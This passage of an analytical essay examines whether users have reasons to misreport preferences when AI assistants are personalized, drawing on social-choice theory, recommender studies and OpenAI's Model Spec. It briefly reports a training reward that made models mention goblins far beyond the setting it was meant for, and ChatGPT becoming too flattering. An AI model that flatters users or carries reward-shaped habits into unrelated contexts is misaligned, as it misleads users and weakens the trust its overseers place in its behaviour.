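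Companies can reduce the conflict by including the user's settings in the training data. If a user had asked for directness, a thumbs-up can then teach the model to be blunt *when a user asks for it*, so the rating is truthful both as feedback to the personal assistant and as training data for the shared model. Anthropic stores preferences with rated conversations, which would make this possible.

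A model may also apply what it learned under one setting in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that one of the rewards used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favor metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins. However, as mentions of the creatures became more common under the Nerdy instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them.

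OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when it reused the model's own replies as examples for later training. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause and mentioned goblins even more often. The reward came from OpenAI rather than from users' ratings, so users weren't influencing one another's assistants here. Still, if a habit of mentioning goblins can spread from a personality that few people chose, bluntness probably can too.

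### Separate channels and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to let users adjust their own assistants through settings that never train the shared model, and use a separate control to say how the model should treat everyone. The person who likes bluntness but wants a gentle shared model could then express both preferences.

ChatGPT users can already get close to this remedy by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". Their instructions and memories then shape only their own assistant, while a thumbs-up still sends the conversation to OpenAI for possible training. This accidental version of the remedy is rather awkward, because users have to find the setting and know that ratings are exempt from it, and they may share a whole private conversation each time they rate a response.

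Even well-designed separate channels make people honest only about their own assistants. In the office example, the user would honestly request 8 for their own assistant. For the shared model, they would ask for 0 instead of the 3 they want, because this lowers the average from 4.8 to 4.5. They would exaggerate in the same way if they had no personal assistant.

Using one number for both jobs limits this exaggeration. Suppose a colleague wants 8 both for themselves and for the shared model, and the other nine reports again average 5. They would ask for about 8.3, because anything higher would make their own assistant too blunt. If the company collects separate numbers, they can ask for 8 for their assistant and 10 for the shared model without making their assistant blunter than they want. A company that separates the channels therefore has a greater need for a rule like the median in the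 shared channel.

The company also loses training data. OpenAI still describes ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped it make GPT-4 more accurate. A second button would probably collect fewer ratings than the present one, because people would have to do extra work for the benefit of strangers.

Meta's results suggest that a company could recover part of this loss. When its engineers trained the model on recent messages from users instead of messages sent to earlier versions, one measure of engagement rose by 10.6% and another by 1.6%. The messages themselves were valuable, and annotators could judge which replies were better. A company could do the same and ignore users' ratings. Users would then have less to gain by distorting their behavior, though the company would still be using their conversations. It would also rely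 on a much smaller group of judges, who would each have more influence than any user had and may want different things from an assistant than users do.

Another compromise is to separate feedback about facts from feedback about taste. If an assistant gives the wrong date for a treaty, the date is wrong for every user, so the correction can safely be applied for everyone. If someone finds the assistant too blunt, the company can use that complaint to adjust only that person's instance. Shared training would then keep much of the feedback that made GPT-4 more accurate and leave out the ratings people are most likely to disagree about.

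However, the results of Hilel and colleagues are about facts, so a company would have to check corrections before training on them. It could also limit how many ratings on one subject it accepts from each account, but only while it still knows who sent them. Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback before using it. This protects privacy, but without the IDs, 250 ratings from one person may look the same as one rating each from 250 people.

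## Caring about what other people's assistants do

A teacher may hope that assistants won't write pupils' essays, and someone else may wish that nobody's assistant told dirty jokes. These preferences are *other-regarding* because they concern how other people's assistants behave, whereas *self-regarding* preferences concern only one's own assistant. The case for personalization assumes that people's preferences are all self-regarding, or at least that their reports can't affect anyone else's assistant.

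People have other-regarding preferences for two reasons. Another person's assistant may affect them, for example by negotiating against them, publishing a rumor about them or filling their inbox. They may also disapprove of what someone does with an assistant in private, even when it doesn't affect them.

### When an assistant affects a third party

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which an AI system can be aligned. *Direct alignment* means pursuing the goals of the system's operator, regardless of the effects on others. *Social alignment* means pursuing goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. The two differ when a system has *externalities*, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated for them. Examples include intrusive surveillance and tricking consumers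 into a purchase.

Personalization is a way to achieve direct alignment for each user. If a landlord wants an assistant that frightens tenants into paying for repairs they don't owe, better personalization makes the tenants worse off. The tenants can make their own assistants as tough as they like, but they can't change the landlord's.

Most people care about others to some degree, which solves part of this problem. A considerate landlord, for example, will ask for courteous letters. Korinek and Balwit point out that a perfectly altruistic operator would achieve social alignment without any outside rules. But they warn that an altruist who misjudges what others want becomes a dictator, which is a risk for anyone who tries to steer a shared model for the general good.

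Not every externality calls for a remedy. When two companies compete using AI, the winner harms the loser, and most societies allow this as long as consumers benefit and both companies obey the law. Social alignment in this sense requires only that a system respect the rankings that society broadly agrees on. For example, people widely agree that an assistant shouldn't defraud anyone, but disagree about how hard it may haggle.

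People's settings for their own assistants reveal little about what limits they would want on everyone's assistants. Suppose 50 people apply for the same apartment, and each applicant's assistant can send the agent one letter or ten. Sending ten helps an applicant whatever the others do, so all 50 choose ten, even if they would all prefer a limit of one letter each. Nobody's chances improve, and the agent has 500 letters to read. Nobody has misreported a preference, but a provider that looked only at the settings would conclude that its users like persistent assistants.

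### When people disapprove of private use

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) considers choices that seem to be nobody else's business. In Sen's examples, you should be free to have pink walls even if most people would rather see white ones, and to sleep on your back or your belly even if a majority is "nosey enough" to have a view on it. Sen showed that even a very weak version of this principle can conflict with giving people what they unanimously prefer.

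As an example of the conflict, suppose two siblings, Mara and Theo, each have a private assistant that can be blunt or gentle. Mara likes hers blunt, but she cares more about Theo having a blunt one, because she thinks gentleness is making him complacent. Theo likes his gentle, but he cares more about Mara having a gentle one, because he thinks bluntness is making her harsh. Each sibling gets 1 point if their own assistant has the style they like and 2 points if the other's assistant has the style they think is best for the other.

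| Mara's assistant | Theo's assistant | Mara's points | Theo's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Gentle | 1 | 1 |
| Gentle | Blunt | 2 | 2 |
| Blunt | Blunt | 3 | 0 |
| Gentle | Gentle | 0 | 3 |

If each sibling chooses their own assistant, Mara picks the blunt one and Theo picks the gentle one, and each gets 1 point. Both would be happier if they swapped, even though each would then use the assistant they like less.

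If Mara has the final say over her own assistant, a blunt assistant for her and a gentle one for Theo must rank above gentle assistants for both. If Theo has the final say over his, gentle assistants for both must rank above a gentle one for Mara and a blunt one for Theo. But both siblings prefer that last outcome to a blunt assistant for Mara and a gentle one for Theo, so a ranking that also respects their shared preference is circular. Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always avoid this kind of circle if it accepts any preferences people might hold, respects unanimous preferences, and gives at least two people the final say over one private choice each.

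The strong claim for personalization was that honesty is everyone's best policy and that no welfare is lost. Sen's result refutes only the second part, because there is another outcome that both siblings would prefer. Mara still can't change Theo's assistant by misreporting what she wants from her own, so she might as well be honest.

Mara and Theo could agree that she will set her assistant to gentle and he will set his to blunt. Both settings would misrepresent their owners' tastes, but both siblings would be better off. Allan Gibbard, who also proved the theorem about voting, argued in 1974 that a sensible account of individual rights should let people bargain them away. The deal is fragile, though, because Mara gets 3 points instead of 2 if she secretly switches back to blunt, and Theo can't check her private setting.

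The conflict arises only when people care fairly strongly about each other's assistants. If the siblings got only half a point from each other's assistants, each would get 1 point from choosing freely and half a point from swapping, so neither would want to trade. But weak feelings can add up across a large population. If 1,000 strangers each lose a hundredth of a point because Theo's assistant is gentle, their combined loss is 10 points, while Theo gains only 1 from having it. A provider that maximized total satisfaction would take his gentle assistant away.

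### Leaving disapproval out of the count

One response is to ignore people's preferences about other people's assistants. Ronald Dworkin proposed the general idea in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he distinguished *personal* preferences, about what I do or get, from *external* preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that only personal preferences should count, because otherwise some people's wishes count twice. Dworkin imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theater. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from their admirers' preferences as well as their own.

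In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), John Harsanyi argued for excluding only antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. He thought that we count other people's preferences out of goodwill toward them, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help them hurt someone else. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues for ignoring both benevolent and malicious concern for others when it goes beyond the person's own welfare.

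Mara wishes Theo's assistant were blunt, and these proposals would treat her wish differently. Dworkin would ignore it because it concerns what somebody else gets. Harsanyi would count it because she means well. Ng would count any distress that Theo's assistant causes her, but not the wish itself.

Dworkin's distinction fits the two kinds of other-regarding preference fairly well. A tenant's objection to threatening letters counts because it is about what happens to the tenant, but someone's dislike of what Theo does in private does not. Many complaints, though, can be framed as either kind. A person who thinks flattering assistants are turning their neighbors into worse voters could say the complaint is about their own life, since they will have to live under the government those neighbors elect.

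Other preferences concern one's own assistant but depend on a view of other people. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats these as a separate problem within what he calls "laundering" preferences. Dworkin had recognized the difficulty, using the example of a white law school applicant who prefers white classmates. The preference is about the applicant's own company, but it rests on prejudice. Dworkin doubted that any vote could separate the two kinds of preference, and saw individual rights as the practical alternative.

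Ignoring all external preferences can also throw away useful information. For example, some people want a shared model to be gentle with people who are upset. Dworkin could reply that upset people's own preferences already count, but this works only if they report them, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to fill in a survey about how a chatbot should behave. A well-meaning stranger's report may then be the only evidence the company gets.

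### How ignored preferences return in disguise

Suppose a company is deciding whether its assistants should tell fortunes. Of 100 users, 40 would enjoy the feature and gain 1 point each. Another 50 would never use it but disapprove of others using it. The company counts only benefits and harms, not disapproval, so honest answers favor the feature by 40 points to 0.

The 50 now have a reason to claim they would be harmed. If each says that a gullible relative will waste money on a fortune-teller's advice, and the company counts each claim as a loss of 1 point, the feature loses by 50 to 40. If the company had counted disapproval, they wouldn't have needed to invent a harm, although they would have had a reason to exaggerate how much they disapproved.

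Write user $i$'s satisfaction as

$$u_i = s_i(a_i) + e_i(a_{-i})$$

where $s_i$ is the value of their own assistant's behavior $a_i$, and $e_i$ is the value they place on the behavior of everyone else's, $a_{-i}$. A company that ignores external preferences asks only about $s_i$. Its rule may be strategyproof for people who care about nothing else, but these users want to maximize the whole sum. If their answers about $s_i$ can change $a_{-i}$, they may gain by answering falsely.

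Users can disguise such a preference as a choice of setting, as the colleague who wanted a gentle shared model did by asking for less bluntness than they liked. That user has to put up with a gentler assistant, whereas someone who claims an imaginary harm gives up nothing. A company could ask for evidence of harm, which a tenant with a threatening letter can easily provide. This would deter some false claims, but it would also exclude people whose injuries are real and hard to document.

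### When overrating helps a minority

Misreporting for other people's sake can also do good. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* studies campaigns in which users deliberately engage with content they think an algorithm neglects, such as books by marginalized authors. The paper gives conditions under which such a campaign makes some users better off and nobody worse off.

The model's recommender works from a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Real recommenders can't observe every rating, so they fill the gaps by assuming that people's tastes follow a few common patterns. The model represents this by splitting the table into patterns, each with a strength called a *singular value*, and dropping every pattern with a strength below some limit. The simplified table is *low-rank*, meaning a few patterns are enough to rebuild it. A pattern is stronger when more people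 share it and when they give higher ratings.

Suppose 100 mainstream readers rate a bestseller 1 and a poetry book 0, while nine poetry readers do the reverse. The strengths of the two patterns are $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and $\sqrt{9} = 3$. If the limit is 4, the recommender drops the poetry pattern and estimates that the poetry readers would rate both books 0. It breaks the tie by popularity and gives them the bestseller. With honest ratings, every mainstream reader gets the book they like and no poetry reader does. The paper proves that this happens whenever two groups like entirely different items and the limit lies between the strength of the majority's weakest pattern and that of the minority's strongest.

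Now suppose 50 of the mainstream readers rate the poetry book 0.8, although they have no interest in it. The strength of the second pattern rises to about 4.6, so the recommender keeps that pattern and the poetry readers get their book. Those 50 mainstream readers still get the bestseller, because they rated it higher.

The campaign has to be the right size. If the 50 rate the poetry book only 0.2, the second pattern's strength reaches about 3.1 and nothing changes. If they rate it above 1, they get the poetry book themselves. The campaign also fails if all 100 mainstream readers rate the book 0.8, because poetry then looks like part of mainstream taste and the second pattern's strength falls to about 2.3.

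The paper's formal guarantee requires stricter conditions than this example meets. It covers niche items whose fans like nothing else, and it doesn't help people with other unusual tastes. The paper also gives a procedure for finding a rating that works, even if the campaigners make some errors about everyone's preferences.

The company may gain too. If it wants accurate recommendations, the campaign improves them. If it earns money from engagement, measured as the sum of all ratings, it gains because the 50 campaigners raise that sum from 109 to 149 in the example. The company therefore has little reason to stop the campaign, even if users see it as a protest against the algorithm.

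### A simulated campaign on Goodreads

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the records of 85,238 users. Each example gave a reader's recent history with young-adult books from before 2015, followed by four books from 2015. The reader had added two of the four to their shelf, and the model had to pick out those two.

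To simulate a campaign, the researchers chose ten books by little-known authors. They altered the records of 80% of the readers who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books and none of the ten. In each record, they replaced the less popular of the reader's two real choices with one of the ten books, and added older books by one, three or seven of the ten authors to the reader's history.

The models were tested on readers who had actually shelved one of the ten books, with books by popular authors as the alternatives. Across all ten books, the model trained on honest records recommended the little-known book in 47 of 149 cases, compared with 145 after the mildest campaign.

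Other readers did slightly worse. In the general test, the share for whom the model picked both books correctly fell from 66.9% to between 64.0% and 65.1%. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as no more than 0.2 percentage points, but that figure also includes readers for whom the model got only one of the two books right. So the experiment, unlike the theory, doesn't show a gain that leaves nobody worse off.

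The improvement is also hard to interpret. The altered records made the ten books correct answers for very many readers, so the model may have learned to recommend them to almost anyone. The targeted tests covered only people who wanted the books, so they can't rule this out. Recruiting 80% of the readers of popular books is also unrealistic, though the researchers expect a smaller campaign would work.

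### How many people try this

The paper's survey of 100 Americans in May 2025 suggests that such motives are fairly common. In the survey, 57 respondents believed their own activity affected what other people saw, and 32 had tried to influence other people's feeds. Twenty of those 32 had engaged with something to get it shown to others, and 20 had avoided something to keep it from spreading, so some had done both.

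Of the 20 who had promoted content, 16 wanted to help sources they liked or morally supported, and six mentioned charity. One had liked, shared and saved a woman's fundraising video to get it onto more people's feeds. Of the 20 who had avoided content, eight wanted to limit material they considered harmful, such as misinformation, and seven mentioned politics.

Many of these actions aren't clearly false reports. Someone who likes a fundraising video because they support the cause is telling the truth about the cause, even if they don't want to watch more fundraising videos. The survey also can't show whether any of these actions changed what other people saw.

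Personal assistants that learn from many users could similarly lose minority tastes, such as a liking for regional slang. Other users could help by praising replies in that slang, even if they don't want it themselves. Their own assistants might then start using it occasionally, a drawback that the 50 readers in the example avoided.

People with worse motives can use the same technique. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* mentions bots and coordinated negative reviews as cases its model could help study. A company that tried to block every insincere rating would stop both kinds of campaign, and it usually can't distinguish them using only the ratings.

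### How much of the claim survives

Users who care only about their own assistants still have no reason to misreport, provided that the other three conditions hold. Users who also care about other people's assistants usually still do best by reporting honestly, as long as their reports affect only their own assistants. The exceptions are people who have struck a bargain, like Mara and Theo, and people whose own best setting depends on what somebody else has chosen. But personalization no longer guarantees that everyone gets the best result available to them.

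When reports also train the shared model, having many users almost removes the motive to misreport, but concern for others restores it. Although an altruist among a million users has as little influence on the model as anyone else, they care about how that influence affects all of them.

Suppose a user wants a bluntness of 8 for themselves and 3 for a shared model that $n$ other people use, and everyone's reports average about 5. Let $c$ be how much this user cares about a squared point of error in one other person's assistant, compared with the same error in their own. Their report moves the shared model by $1/n$ of a point for each point they change it, but $n$ people feel the difference. The two effects cancel out, and for large $n$ the best report is

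$$r = 8 - c\,(5 - 3).$$

Someone who cares half as much about each stranger's assistant as about their own would ask for 7, whether the model serves a thousand people or a million. Most people probably care much less. Someone who cared a hundredth as much about each stranger's assistant as about their own would ask for 7.98, which is practically honest. A campaigner who cared two and a half times as much about each stranger's assistant would ask for 3, and the company would learn nothing about how blunt they like their own assistant to be.

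## Defaults set from many users' data

Users of a personalized system still share a default. Anyone can change it for their own instance, but many never do. New users start with it because the system has no data about them yet. People who use an assistant on a shop's website, or open a chatbot without signing in, usually have no personal settings there. Companies base defaults partly on what many people report, which again gives people a reason to exaggerate. But people who dislike a default can switch away from it, and this changes who gains by exaggerating.

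### How many people change a setting

*Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes an early experiment in which several hundred people sent in their Microsoft Word settings files. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings. Automatic saving was off by default, so nearly everyone was working without it. When interviewed, people said Microsoft must have had a reason for this. In fact, a programmer had filled the file with zeros as a placeholder, zero meant "off", and nobody had supplied the real defaults.

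Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996), in *User Customization of a Word Processor*, found almost the opposite. They collected configuration files from 101 users of WordPerfect, a rival program, after 28 days of ordinary work, and 92% had customized something. Far more users had changed the row of buttons on the screen (77%) than the menus (4%). The program saved a backup every ten minutes by default, and 37% had changed that interval, mostly to make backups more frequent.

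The WordPerfect study is better documented, though Spool reports that users also rarely changed settings in later versions of his experiment. The two studies' findings also differ on who customizes. Spool found that programmers and designers often changed more than 40% of their settings, while Page and colleagues found no significant link with job title or computer experience. In their data, only heavy users of the program tended to customize more. That makes sense if changing a setting takes effort once but helps every time someone uses the program.

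People leave settings alone for different reasons. A column on Microsoft's developer site, MSDN (2011), lists not knowing that a setting can be changed, not knowing where to start, fearing they will break something, and thinking the change isn't worth the trouble. In earlier research that Page and colleagues review, users most often cited a lack of time.

Figures from AI products are more recent but harder to interpret. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, had to pick it from a menu. GPT-5 then introduced a router that made this choice automatically. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a programmer, took this as a sign that few people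 had used the menu.

Some of the others may have preferred quick answers. Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, so they again had to select reasoning manually. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said long waits had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. The change also saved money, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents as the motive. A default may therefore reflect the company's interests as well as its users' wishes.

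Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model. That figure makes the default effect look stronger than it is, because most users couldn't have chosen GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) explains that OpenAI had removed it in August 2025 and, after protests, brought it back only for paying subscribers. The protests also show that a few people care intensely about an option that almost everyone else ignores.

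### How switching changes the incentive

Suppose the default for bluntness is 5. Users lose a point of satisfaction for each point between their assistant's setting and the one they want, and changing the setting costs them 1 point in time and trouble. If $t_i$ is what user $i$ wants, $d$ is the default and $c$ is the cost of switching, the user's loss is

$$\min(|t_i - d|,\; c).$$

A user who wants 5.6 keeps the default and loses 0.6, while a user who wants 9 switches and loses 1. The table shows both users' losses under different defaults, with and without a personal setting.

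| Default | Wants 5.6, no setting | Wants 5.6, with setting | Wants 9, no setting | Wants 9, with setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a personal setting, the user who wants 9 has the most at stake and gains from every small increase in the default. That user gains nothing until the default passes 8 if a personal setting is available. The user who wants 5.6 still gains from a small increase, and so has a reason to exaggerate. Personalization limits each user's stake in the default to the trouble of switching, and the users who had the most at stake no longer have a reason to exaggerate for the sake of a small change.

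Users who would switch away from the default anyway have no selfish reason to report honestly either. What they report about the default doesn't affect their own assistants, so they may answer carelessly or use their reports to influence other people's assistants.

If the company sets the default to the median request, honesty is still a best choice for every user, because the option to switch only limits how much a user loses when the median moves away from them. But when users can switch, the median may be a poor default. Suppose 45 users want 2, 10 want 5 and 45 want 8. If nobody can switch, a default of 5 is best, with a total loss of 270 points, compared with 300 for a default of 2. If everyone can switch and each person who does loses 1 point, 90 people switch from a default of 5 and 55 from a default of 2, so the total loss is 90 points for the first and 55 for the second. The company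 should then choose a setting that suits one large group and let the others change it.

If the company sets the default to the most common request, users can sometimes gain by lying, as voters can in elections. Suppose 40 users want 2, 35 want 7 and 25 want 7.8. If everyone is honest, the default is 2, and the users who want 7.8 lose 1 point each by switching away from it. If they ask for 7 instead, the default becomes 7 and they lose 0.8 points each, so each gains only 0.2 points by lying.

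### Users who don't know about the setting

The cap applies only to people who know they can switch. Someone who wants a bluntness of 9 but has never heard of the setting loses the full 4 points, just as they would with a shared model. If they think rating answers is their only way to influence the assistant, they also have just as much reason to exaggerate.

They may not know how to use that influence, though, because a person who has never opened the settings page probably hasn't studied how ratings affect training. Spool's interviews suggest that users may also accept a default as advice, instead of trying to change it, if they assume the company chose it carefully.

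The best default also depends on how many people know about the setting. In the example with groups of 45, 10 and 45, suppose the same share of each group knows about it. The middle default of 5 has a lower total loss than the default of 2 if that share is below about 46%, and a higher total loss if it is above. If as few people use the setting as in Spool's experiment, the company should keep the default at 5.

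Making a setting easier to find therefore reduces exaggeration as well as helping the people who use it. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a "Think" button that free users can tap for deeper reasoning. A visible button is easier to find than a menu of model names, but users who have to tap it for every hard question still have more at stake in the default than people who can set a preference once.

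### Written rules and public surveys

Ratings are only one source of defaults. OpenAI also writes rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as an evolving text that the company revises based on experience with its products and public feedback. Someone still has to decide what a written rule should be, but the rule can then hold a default steady even if the ratings favor something else, as they did when ChatGPT became too flattering.

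OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey intended to help set model defaults. It calls those defaults "powerful" and says that no single set of behaviors is likely to suit everyone. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies by their own preference and explained their choices. They also scored written criteria for a good answer and added their own.

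OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models used these disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

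This process makes it hard for a participant to exaggerate effectively. Someone could rank a reply they quite like last to help their favorite, as in the small election with five annotators. But they couldn't easily predict how a model would summarize their answers, what rule it would propose, or whether OpenAI would accept it. For the same reason, it's hard for honest participants to know whether OpenAI understood them. OpenAI says it didn't check the final proposals with participants, and that so much automation may weaken the legitimacy of the process.

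The scores for individual criteria leave more room for exaggeration. According to a later OpenAI post about a dataset built on the same prompts, a positive score means the model should do something, a negative score means it should avoid it, and the size of the score, from 0 to 10, shows how much the participant cares. These scores can reveal a minority's strong feelings, which a simple count of votes would miss, but a participant whose true score is 4 can report 10.

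The survey also asked people which replies they preferred, not what the default should be. A participant who likes very blunt answers, and would set their own assistant that way, has no personal stake in a moderate default. The default most affects people who will never change it. A company could ask participants whether they customize their assistants and give more weight to those who don't, but this would give people a reason to lie about customizing too.

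OpenAI suggests that it might eventually define several defaults reflecting different values. If each default served people with similar tastes, fewer people would need to switch. But if the company based each default on fewer people's reports, each person would have more influence over it.

### Whether pooled training rewards exaggeration

Pooled training fits one model to many people's choices without recording who made each one. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that it is strategyproof when labelers are fully consistent, always choosing the answer they prefer. Their proof assumes that every question has two possible answers and that preferences are *linear*, meaning that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features.

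Pooled training adjusts the model until its choices match the labelers' choices on average, feature by feature. Because preferences are linear, people's welfare depends only on those averages. This is why the trained model has the same average effect as answering like a randomly drawn labeler. If $p_n$ is how often labeler $n$ picks the blunter of two answers, and all $N$ labelers count equally, this procedure gives the blunt answer with probability

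$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n.$$

A fully consistent labeler who prefers the blunt answer already has $p_n = 1$, however much they care, and can't raise it. Honesty is also a best choice under any other rule that settles each question by a vote, such as majority voting, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely to be chosen. But this depends on there being only two answers, because with three or more, voters under majority-style rules can again gain by ranking a strong rival last.

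Labelers who are less consistent can exaggerate their preferences. Someone who values the blunt answer 1 point more than the gentle one, and so picks it 73% of the time, can pick it every time instead. With ten labelers, this raises the model's chance of being blunt by 2.7 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a labeler always gains by exaggerating how strongly they care. No amount of exaggeration is optimal, because exaggerating more always helps slightly more.

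If a careful person gives more consistent labels than a hurried one with the same tastes, pooled training gives the careful person more influence. It seems harsh to call it lying when a labeler always chooses the answer they really prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues recognize this difficulty and define a misreport as choosing according to false preferences, not changing individual labels afterward, because a labeler who changes a label may only be correcting a mistake.

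How consistent people are depends on the question. In one of Wojtowicz and colleagues' datasets, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and they changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated comparisons. People choosing between two similar chatbot replies may well be less consistent. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as consistency rises, but it may persist for choices between nearly equal options, where people are most likely to change their minds.

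The result also assumes that labelers can't choose how much weight they get. In a survey, the company can fix how many questions each person answers. With a thumbs-up button, users can't make a single label count more, but someone who rates ten times as often supplies ten times as many labels.

### Why a different training method allows manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume linear preferences, but they find that labelers can manipulate training. The methods in the paper use each labeler's choices to estimate how much that labeler cares about each feature. One method adds up the estimates and picks the policy with the highest total value, so a labeler can change the result by misreporting how much a feature matters to them.

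Their simplest example has two labelers and two possible replies. To give its numbers a meaning, suppose reply A scores 0.5 for directness and 0.5 for warmth, while reply B scores 0.75 for directness and 0 for warmth. The first labeler cares only about directness and the second only about warmth. A is then worth 0.5 to each, for a total of 1, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second, so the system chooses A if both labelers report honestly.

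Now the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like directness. Their reported value for A falls to 0, so the reported totals are 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the system chooses B. The first labeler's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

With pooled training and fully consistent labelers, the same lie would have no effect. The first labeler already votes for B and the second for A, so the model gives each reply half the time, and pretending to dislike warmth wouldn't give the first labeler a second vote. But total satisfaction averages 0.875, while always giving reply A would produce 1. The votes don't show that the second labeler cares more about the choice, so training on them can't identify A as the better compromise.

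Commercial training shares some traits with both settings. Companies often pool labels from many people, but the labels are noisy and the usual last step favors the highest-scoring answers. People therefore still have some reason to exaggerate, even if nobody can directly report the importance of each feature.

### What vote-like rules cost

Ignoring how strongly people care can make a default much worse for the group. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers prefer a gentle answer by 0.2 points and the other 40 prefer a blunt one by 3 points. The blunt answer is better overall because the 40 gain 120 points in total from it and the 60 lose only 12. With noisy but honest labels, the first group picks the gentle answer only 55% of the time, while the second picks the blunt one 95% of the time. The trained model is then blunt about 65% of the time. If all labelers always pick the answer they prefer, the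 model is blunt only 40% of the time, which is worse for the group than flipping a coin. A majority vote would do worse still, because the model would always be gentle.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this welfare loss for a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and does what they want. Pooled training has the same average effect if labelers are fully consistent and each person's share of the labels is the same on every question. The table shows how much welfare the random dictatorship loses compared with the model that maximizes total welfare. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people favoring the more and less popular answers, so a margin of 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80% to 20%.

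| Choices in the dataset | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot reply is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable crash | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The more people agree, the less it matters whose choice the system follows. Some of the loss comes from ignoring how strongly people feel, and some from sometimes following the minority. Even when 80% of people prefer one answer and everyone cares equally, a random dictatorship gives the other answer a fifth of the time. Majority voting on each question would avoid the second part of the loss and would still be strategyproof.

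These figures are for a single model that nobody can adjust. If people have personal settings, those most likely to use them are people with strong preferences, who can also lose the most under vote-like rules. In the example with 100 labelers, suppose a person loses 1 point by switching. Each member of the blunt group loses 3 points whenever the shared model gives a gentle answer, so over many conversations they would switch.

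Users who know about a setting that works as promised lose at most the effort of changing a bad default. Personalization therefore makes a strategyproof default less necessary and also reduces the harm it can do. The company can count votes and ignore how strongly people say they feel, because people with strong feelings can change their own assistants. Users who don't know about the setting would still bear the full harm of a bad default.

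## The dispute over how far personalization may go

Users can change a default they dislike, but they cannot override the bounds on personalization, which determine the options available to everyone. Even people with entirely separate assistants therefore share the decision about where to set those bounds, and they may have reasons to misreport their preferences when they take part in it.

### What companies let users change

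In 2023, OpenAI promised to let users customize ChatGPT within limits defined by society. It wanted limits because extreme customization could help people use the model maliciously and could produce flattering assistants that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". OpenAI said that setting all the limits alone would break its charter's commitment to avoid concentrating power unduly, so it wanted public input on hard limits as well as defaults.

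OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every rule for its models a level of authority. The table shows four of the levels.

| Level | Example | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | No help with creating biological weapons | Nothing |
| System | Rules that vary with the user's age | Only OpenAI |
| User | Being truthful and objective | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
| Guideline | Not swearing | Any hint of a different wish, such as a request to talk like a realistic pirate |

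Developers who build products on OpenAI's models rank between system and user, so their instructions take precedence over their customers' wishes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a fairly small set of rules that users and developers can't override and a larger set of adjustable defaults. For example, ChatGPT should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but it should not help a user make a bomb.

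How much a user's preference can change the assistant's behavior also depends on how the user expresses it. OpenAI promises that personalization in ChatGPT will never override anything above the guideline level, whereas an explicit instruction can also override user-level defaults. These rules seem to mean that ChatGPT may start swearing because its user does, but shouldn't slant its facts based on a guess about the user's politics. The user has to ask for that openly. This gives people less reason to misrepresent their preferences in ordinary conversation, at least on subjects where ChatGPT shouldn't act on hints.

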